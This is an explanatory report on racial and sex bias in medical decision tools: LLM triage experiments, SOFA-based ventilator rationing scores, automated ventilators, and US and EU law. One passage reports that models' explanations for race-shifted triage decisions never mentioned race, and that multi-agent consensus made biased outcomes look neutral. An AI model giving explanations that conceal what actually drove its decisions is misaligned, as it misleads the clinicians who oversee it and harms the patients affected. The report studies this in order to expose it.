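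Wang and colleagues ran every model three times in each arrangement, or 60 runs in total. In 57 runs, the Black version received more urgent triage on average than the White version, and in the other three there was no difference. The table combines the four arrangements, with about 1,440 pairs of decisions per model.

| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Average shift toward urgency for the Black version, in triage levels |
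|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 97 | 25 | 0.050 |
| Mistral | 107 | 47 | 0.042 |
| MedGemma | 92 | 24 | 0.047 |
| Phi-4 | 72 | 25 | 0.033 |
| Llama | 70 | 0 | 0.049 |

The teams gave both versions the same triage level about 92% of the time. The average shift for Black patients was equivalent to moving four or five of every 100 up one level. The shift was smaller for the Hispanic and Asian versions, about 0.03 and 0.02 levels, and went in the same direction in nearly every combination of model and arrangement.

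The count of 57 out of 60 makes the result look more certain than it is. Every run used the same 120 cases, so a few borderline cases could have produced much of the shift each time, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. But models from five developers all shifted in the same direction, which would be surprising if only chance were involved.

The results for sex are weaker. Wang and colleagues tested only Qwen3, on 118 cases, and found no difference between men and women in the team's final decisions. In one arrangement, the first round of discussion changed the copies' imaging recommendations unequally in ten cases, always in favor of men. The researchers call this finding exploratory.

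The title refers to how a team can make a biased decision look like a neutral consensus. In one case, a 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 rated the White version of the case 3. For the Black version, three copies chose 2 and two chose 3, but those two switched to 2 after seeing the other answers. Both final decisions were unanimous and defensible, so someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

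In a separate run, Wang and colleagues asked two of the models to explain their choices. None of the 1,983 explanations for the pairs with different triage levels mentioned race, so reading them would not have shown whether race affected those choices.

Telling the model to ignore race at the final step barely changed the gap, and removing race from the case description at that step had just as little effect, because the copies' earlier ratings already reflected it. Wang and colleagues reduced the gap more by giving each copy a different version of the patient. When every copy could see all the others' answers, the gap between the copies that saw the Black and White versions shrank by 67% to 94%. But leaving race out for every copy eliminates the gap by design, and it did not make the models meaningfully less accurate, so the more elaborate method would be useful mainly if other details still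 revealed the patient's race.

### Larger tests and mixed results

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a much larger test. Nine models gave more than 1.7 million answers to questions about 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

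Some of the same researchers later found shifts in the opposite direction. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave 12 models 100 invented cases and collected 2.04 million responses. Compared with cases that gave no social description, the models referred homeless patients for mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often and recommended brain scans for low-income patients 4.0 points more often. The differences were smaller when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. The number of responses makes these estimates precise for the 100 cases, but they may not hold for other patients.

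Race and sex had large effects in a test that forced a model to choose between two patients. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, asked a GPT-5 model to make 30,618 of these choices about scarce services, such as an early specialist appointment or a place in a home monitoring program. They told the model that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. The table shows how often the model would choose a patient who differed from the other in only one respect. A rate of 50% would mean no preference.

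| Patient | Compared with | Chance of selection | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% | 16.48 |
| Black | White | 66.3% | 8.07 |
| Asian | White | 62.8% | 4.83 |
| Woman | Man | 56.8% | 2.35 |
| High-status professional | Hourly or service worker | 30.5% | 0.06 |

The odds ratios make the effects look larger than the probabilities do, probably because the model strongly preferred the patient listed first in the prompt. It chose that patient in 76.6% of comparisons, which left fewer choices for race or sex to change. The test also gave the model no clinical reason to prefer either patient and no option to draw lots. It therefore measures how the model breaks ties, and a real difference in need might outweigh these preferences.

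Other tests found little effect on the urgency models assigned to cases. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, a system that bases its answers on medical literature, on 100 emergency cases with 20 social labels. Its recommendations for triage, tests and treatment were consistent across the labels, but it recommended mental health screening for 9% of patients without a label and between 78% and 87% of homeless patients.

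*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested a consumer service on 60 cases, each in 16 versions. Among patients who clearly needed care within two days, the service underestimated the urgency in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for White patients. The counts were also 19 for women and 16 for men. Chance could easily explain either gap, but the odds ratio of 1.96 had an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the test could have missed a large effect.

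The same study found a serious error that affected every group. In 28 of 32 answers about a patient whose asthma attack was progressing toward respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. A test that looked only for differences between groups could miss an error like this.

Models may also favor different groups on different tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested less pain medication for women. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites one study in which GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for underrepresented racial groups and another that found no racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

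Few studies appear to have tested whether a model would admit a patient to intensive care or recommend intubation, so the triage results are only indirect evidence about the treatment gaps in hospital records.

### Why models may favor Black patients

A shift toward more urgent care for Black patients is the opposite of the pattern in the large US cohort study, where ICU doctors intubated Black patients less often than comparable White patients. Both findings can be true, because triage and intubation are different decisions and developers did not build these language models to copy ICU doctors.

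The language models that Wang and colleagues tested recommended admission slightly more often for the Black version of a patient, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, by contrast, a model trained on records from the same Boston emergency department predicted lower chances of admission for Black and Hispanic patients. When race was among its inputs, the model identified fewer of the patients in these groups who were admitted. The two results are only roughly comparable because this study compared different patients, while Wang and colleagues compared versions of the same patient.

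Tuning against bias could explain why the language models favored minority patients. If developers more consistently penalize answers that disadvantage minorities than answers that favor them, a model may learn to favor minority patients. Gandhi and Balas's results partly fit this explanation, since the model also favored patients who looked disheveled and ranked executives and major donors lower. But it ranked unemployed patients below hourly workers (odds ratio 0.68), which does not fit a general tendency to favor disadvantaged people. Gandhi and Balas could not determine whether the pattern came from tuning, the original training text or how the model interpreted the prompt.

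Models may also have learned that some diseases are more common or more dangerous in Black patients. In *Uncovering bias and variability in how large language models attribute cardiovascular risk*, Chan and Kwek (2025) found that a version of ChatGPT usually attributed higher cardiovascular risk to Black patients than to White patients. A model with this association might treat chest pain as more urgent in a Black patient. But the ChatGPT version they tested also attributed higher risk to men than to women, so this kind of association would not explain why the GPT-5 model favored women.

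Or the models may be overcorrecting. Medical literature often describes doctors underestimating how ill Black patients are, and a model might add urgency to compensate. The Lisbon researchers suggested that physicians in their experiment had done something similar. When Wang and colleagues added a warning about stereotypes and an instruction to treat all groups alike to every prompt, the average gap grew from 0.044 to 0.071 triage levels. This is consistent with overcorrection, but the warning may instead have made the models more sensitive to race.

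These explanations can overlap, since tuning could itself teach a model to overcorrect. Researchers could test them separately:

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning against bias | The same model before and after tuning | The shift appears or grows after tuning |
| Learned risk | Illnesses that are more common in Black patients and illnesses that are not | The shift occurs mainly in the more common illnesses |
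| Overcorrection | A prompt that warns of bias against Black patients and one that mentions race neutrally | The warning widens the shift more |

Tests that change only the patient's race should include a version with no race and one with an irrelevant label, such as "left-handed." Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the word "Black" raises the urgency a model assigns, the word "White" lowers it, or any unusual description makes the model more cautious. ChatGPT Health's testers stated race only for Black patients, so their comparison can't separate the effect of describing a patient as Black from the effect of mentioning race at all.

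*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) uses activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal state while it processes a prompt and see how the output changes. If changing the part that represents race also changed the model's estimate of disease risk, the learned-risk explanation would be more plausible.

Human triage errs in the opposite direction from the language models. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 US emergency departments. Staff underestimated the urgency for 3.3% of patients, and did so about 19% more often for Black patients than for White patients. That gap is roughly six per 1,000 patients, while the models moved 40 to 50 per 1,000 up a level. The models' shift would correct the staff's errors only if it moved up the patients whose urgency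 staff would have underestimated. Otherwise, it would mostly send other patients ahead in the queue and leave the original errors in place.

### From written cases to hospital patients

The case of the man with a fever contained only a few lines about his symptoms and history, with no temperature or blood pressure. Mentioning race may affect a model's answer more when the prompt contains so little other information, and the dizziness study supports this. Staff on a ward can examine the patient again, order tests and reject the model's advice, so a change in a model's answer does not necessarily change the patient's care.

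Naming a patient's race in the first sentence is a stronger cue than most hospital records provide. In those records, race may be missing, wrong, or in a separate field that the model never receives. A short case that conspicuously mentions race also resembles a test for bias, and a model may respond to it differently than to an ordinary chart.

A prompt that leaves out the patient's race can still reveal it through other details, such as the wording of nursing notes. Wang and colleagues cite *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) as evidence that bias can persist in this way. A test that changes only the word for race would miss this bias.

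Wang and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, not just each model in it, by running it once for each version of a patient and comparing the final decisions. A hospital could do this with its own charts before staff see any of the system's advice. It would need to repeat the test whenever the developer updated a model, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

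## Hospital use: rationing scores, deployed tools and legal duties

In the spring of 2020, many US hospitals prepared to use a formula to decide who would get a ventilator if COVID-19 patients outnumbered the machines. Their plans, called crisis standards of care, replaced first come, first served with a ranking by chance of survival. Most plans estimated that chance from the SOFA score, which adds up points for dysfunction in six organ systems.

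### How the rationing scores worked

A typical plan sorted patients into tiers by SOFA score. The hospital would treat everyone in the first tier, then move down until the ventilators ran out. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, applied three widely imitated sets of tiers to 111,885 ICU stays by Black and White patients in eICU. The last column shows how many of the Black patients' stays each plan would, in their judgment, rank too low in a severe shortage, when only the first tier gets ventilators.

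| Plan | SOFA score for first tier | Deaths in first tier, White patients | Deaths in first tier, Black patients | Black patients' stays ranked too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 2,601 (15.6%) |
| New York | 0–7 | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1,501 (9.0%) |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 1,086 (6.5%) |

Under every plan, Black patients in the first tier died less often than White patients in the same tier, so their scores overstated how sick they were. Miller and colleagues then found that they had to raise the cut-off for Black patients by two points to give eligible Black and White patients the same adjusted odds of death. The last column shows how many stays this change would move into the first tier.

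Two points may be too large a correction. The 2,601 stays in the Pennsylvania row are those of Black patients with scores of 6 or 7. The published counts imply that 9.4% of these stays ended in death, compared with 11.1% for White patients with the same scores and 16.6% for White patients with a score of 8. By a rough calculation that ignores differences between hospitals, the score overstated Black patients' risk near the cut-off by about half a point. The average for the whole first tier can differ more between the two groups, because it also depends on how many patients in each group were at very low risk.

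### The kidney points

Part of the error comes from how SOFA scores the kidneys, since it gives points for high creatinine regardless of how long it has been high. Suppose two patients have pneumonia and each gets a combined 4 points for lungs and circulation. One has been on dialysis for years and gets another 4 points for kidneys that are no worse than a month ago. With a total of 8, that patient drops out of the first tier in Pennsylvania and New York.

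In the eICU data, Black patients had a history of kidney disease in 20.4% of stays, and White patients in 11.9%. At the same number of kidney points, Black patients had lower odds of death than White patients (odds ratio 0.91, 0.88 to 0.95). Miller and colleagues also cite evidence that creatinine is higher on average in Black people than in White people whose kidneys work equally well. The clotting points had the opposite error, with Black patients having higher odds of death at the same number of points (odds ratio 1.09). The other four components showed no clear difference.

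Age matters too, because the Black patients were almost eight years younger on average and SOFA does not include age. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* tested how much adding it would help. In the group used to build the new score, 20.5% of Black patients died, while SOFA alone had predicted 23.6% and SOFA with age predicted 22.7%. Adding age therefore removed less than a third of the overestimate, and it removed even less in a second group of patients.

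*The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 ICU patients in which SOFA and two other severity scores predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

### A score that Boston hospitals nearly used

In April and May 2020, six Boston-area hospitals in the same network as the hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data scored their ICU patients in case they had to ration care, which they never did. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the scores of 498 of these patients. Each patient received 1 to 4 points for the SOFA score and 0, 2 or 4 points for chronic illness or short life expectancy. Patients with totals of 6 to 8 would have had the lowest priority.

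Twelve of 79 Black patients (15.2%) were in that last group, compared with 34 of 419 other patients (8.1%). This difference was barely statistically significant, and the difference between Black and White patients alone was not significant.

The Boston score does not appear to have misjudged Black patients' risk. It ranked patients by risk of death about as accurately among Black patients (0.76, where 0.5 is chance) as among White patients (0.78). Of the Black patients, 72% had COVID-19, compared with 32% of the White patients, and Riviello and colleagues think the Black patients were sicker. Even with the kidney points corrected, a perfectly accurate score would give lower priority to a group whose members arrived sicker, including when poverty or poor earlier care had made them so.

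Some ethicists have proposed a lottery instead. Riviello and colleagues tested one on the 244 patients who had received ventilation. They counted an extra death for each patient who had actually survived but would have gone without a ventilator. If only the top group got ventilators, 140 patients would go without. The score would cause 76 extra deaths and a lottery 88, a difference that chance could explain. In a milder shortage, with 30 patients going without, the score would cause 8 extra deaths and a lottery 23. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group.

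In the severe shortage, the score caused extra deaths among 18 of 41 Black patients (44%) and 58 of 203 other patients (29%), a difference of borderline statistical significance.

### Simulating a shortage in Rochester

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) compared more plans in a simulation based on 3,707 hospital admissions of ventilated patients in Rochester, New York. The simulation repeatedly drew pairs of patients and gave each pair one ventilator. The patient with higher priority under the plan got it and had the same outcome as in reality, while the other was assumed to die. The table shows how many more lives per 1,000 patients each plan saved than a lottery.

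| Plan | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 | 29.1 |
| Colorado, 2020 (SOFA, chronic illness and age) | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 | 26.3 |
| Lowest SOFA score first | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| New York, 2015 (three SOFA tiers) | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 13.1 |
| Maryland, 2021 (SOFA tiers and chronic illness) | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

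White patients in Rochester had the highest average SOFA score (3.7, compared with 3.5 for Black and 3.1 for Hispanic patients) and were the oldest. Plans that favored lower scores or younger patients therefore gave more ventilators to Black and Hispanic patients. Under the age plan, 60% of Black, 65% of Hispanic and 47% of White patients got a ventilator.

New York's plan came closest to treating the groups equally, mainly because it put 86% of the patients in its first tier and so left most cases to a lottery. The paper's abstract describes Maryland's plan as equal too, but the detailed results show that it saved somewhat more Black and Hispanic patients than White patients.

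Herington and colleagues argue that choosing New York's plan for its equality would be "levelling down," making some groups worse off without much benefit to anyone else. Their argument fits the comparison with ranking by SOFA score alone. For a population like Rochester's 3,707 admissions, switching from New York's tiers to that ranking would save about 14 more Black patients, 5 more Hispanic patients and 3 fewer White patients. The argument is weaker for the age plan, which would save about 49 more Black patients and 20 more Hispanic patients but about 25 fewer White patients.

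The age plan also saved the most years of life, about 3,400 per 1,000 patients compared with about 400 under New York's plan. However, ranking patients by age may be illegal. The choice of plan matters less in a mild shortage. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the age plan saved only about five more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery.

The simulation probably overstates the deaths caused by withholding ventilators, because it assumes that every patient denied one dies, and some would survive. In the earlier Boston predictions for different intubation thresholds, mortality was only 3.6 percentage points higher when doctors ventilated 19% of patients instead of 72%. Riviello and colleagues had a better reason to make the same assumption, because their hospitals were intubating patients only after other breathing support had failed. The Rochester figures also rest on only 152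 admissions of Hispanic patients. The published intervals are very narrow because they reflect the simulation's 1,000 repetitions, not the small number of patients.

### Why the cohorts disagree

Unlike the Rochester study, two studies of COVID-19 patients found higher scores in Black patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* analyzed 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system. Black patients had higher odds of scoring 6 or more than White patients did, but Hispanic patients did not. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores in Black patients at another health system, but no clear difference in deaths or ICU admissions.

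The Yale study included everyone hospitalized with COVID-19, while the Rochester study included only patients who were already intubated, two-thirds of whom did not have COVID-19. Rochester also has two major hospital systems, and Herington and colleagues suspect that sicker Black and Hispanic patients may have gone to the one not in the study.

A group's scores can overstate its risk of death even when they are no higher than another group's. In eICU, Black and White patients had the same median score of 4, yet Black patients with low scores died less often than White patients with low scores. In Rochester, race did not predict survival after adjustment for SOFA score, age and chronic illness. But that study included only 577 admissions of Black patients, compared with 16,688 in eICU, so it could easily have missed an error of the size found in eICU.

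### How the rules changed

The Massachusetts rationing plan of April 7, 2020, gave patients penalty points for chronic illnesses. Advocates objected that these illnesses were more common among minority patients and people with disabilities. Under the revised plan of April 20, doctors instead judged whether the patient was likely to die within one year or within five.

The change may not have helped. Under the old rule, 3 of 35 Black patients (9%) and 16 of 195 others (8%) in the Boston hospitals got the maximum penalty. Under the new rule, 9 of 44 Black patients (20%) and 34 of 224 others (15%) did. Each rule was applied to a different group of patients, and the groups were too small to tell whether the racial gap changed. The new rule also relied more on doctors' judgment, which could introduce its own bias.

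In 2021 Colorado adopted a modified SOFA score meant to reduce the racial bias attributed to creatinine. Herington and colleagues simulated the December 2020 version, so their results do not show whether the modification reduced that bias.

Miller and colleagues also discuss reserving some ventilators for patients from disadvantaged areas and ranking patients only within each category, or breaking ties in favor of patients from those areas. Either option could help a group that arrives sicker, which a more accurate score cannot do.

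### Alerts and self-adjusting ventilators

Most software that hospitals use in intensive care has a more limited role. A deterioration or sepsis alert calculates a patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results and notifies staff when it passes a cut-off. If doctors tend to overlook illness in women, an alert could narrow the gap, because the same measurements trigger it for either sex. But staff have to take those measurements, and an alert that uses lactate would have less data on women where doctors retest their lactate less often, as the Boston doctors did.

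Some ventilators can automatically adjust the oxygen based on readings from a finger sensor, and set the size of each breath from the patient's sex and height. Setting breath size this way would replace the round-number settings that give many women oversized breaths, but only if staff enter the correct height.

Automatic oxygen control could make sensor errors more harmful. Suppose a ventilator keeps the sensor's reading at 94%, and the sensor is accurate in light skin but reads 1.5 points too high in dark skin. A patient with dark skin would spend days at a true saturation of 92.5%, while one with light skin stayed at 94%. A nurse might notice that the patient looked unwell and turn up the oxygen, but the ventilator adjusts it using only the sensor's reading.

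Hospitals that adopt such tools need to compare results by group, because better care overall does not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. For example, when US doctors began setting ventilators to deliver smaller breaths, both sexes benefited but the gap between them widened.

### US law on decision tools

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools." *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, explains that the term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not. The rule therefore covers both paper SOFA charts and neural networks used for this purpose,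 but not scheduling or staffing software.

The rule has three parts. The first, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids hospitals to discriminate through these tools. The other two, reprinted by CustomsMobile (2024), require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk that using them leads to discrimination. The rule applies to hospitals and others that receive federal money, not to software makers as such.

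On a plain reading, the duty to look for risky tools misses some of the most important ones. It covers a rationing plan that uses age and a ventilator that uses sex, but not SOFA, which has no such input, or the care management algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients by ranking patients by cost. A developer could even exempt a model from the duty by deleting race, sex and age from the data, although other variables might still reveal them. The general ban would still apply to all these tools. HHS also told hospitals and other covered organizations in a letter that the rule does not prescribe how they must look for risks.

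Hospitals had to comply by May 1, 2025. The American College of Radiology warned at the time that HHS's enforcement plans had become unclear after the department reorganized and removed several compliance guides from its website.

The rule on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) does not include the rule on decision tools in its list of affected provisions. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the remaining protections, including those against discrimination by race and age.

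A change to the regulations under another civil rights law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may matter more. Title VI bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. HHS's regulations also banned disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a racial group without any intent to discriminate. A rationing score that unintentionally ranks Black patients too low is a typical case. HHS ended liability for disparate impact on July 23, 2026, though it will still consider statistical gaps as possible evidence of intent.

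HHS removed the disparate impact provisions only from its Title VI regulations, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 also follows the disparate impact model. If so, hospitals could still be liable for a tool with unintended racial effects. But Section 1557 builds on older civil rights laws, including Title VI, so hospitals may argue that it now requires proof of intent too.

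HHS also removed a provision that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups, according to LeadingAge. A hospital that corrected SOFA by raising the cut-off only for Black patients would therefore risk a complaint of intentional discrimination. Changing the kidney points for everyone, as Colorado did, would carry less legal risk.

### The European Union's AI Act

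The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places more of the burden on makers. It classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must certify the device, and many systems that recommend treatment fall into this category. Makers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for likely biases and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must assign trained staff to oversee the system and must monitor how it performs. Under the Act's original timetable, the requirements for medical devices apply only from August 2027.
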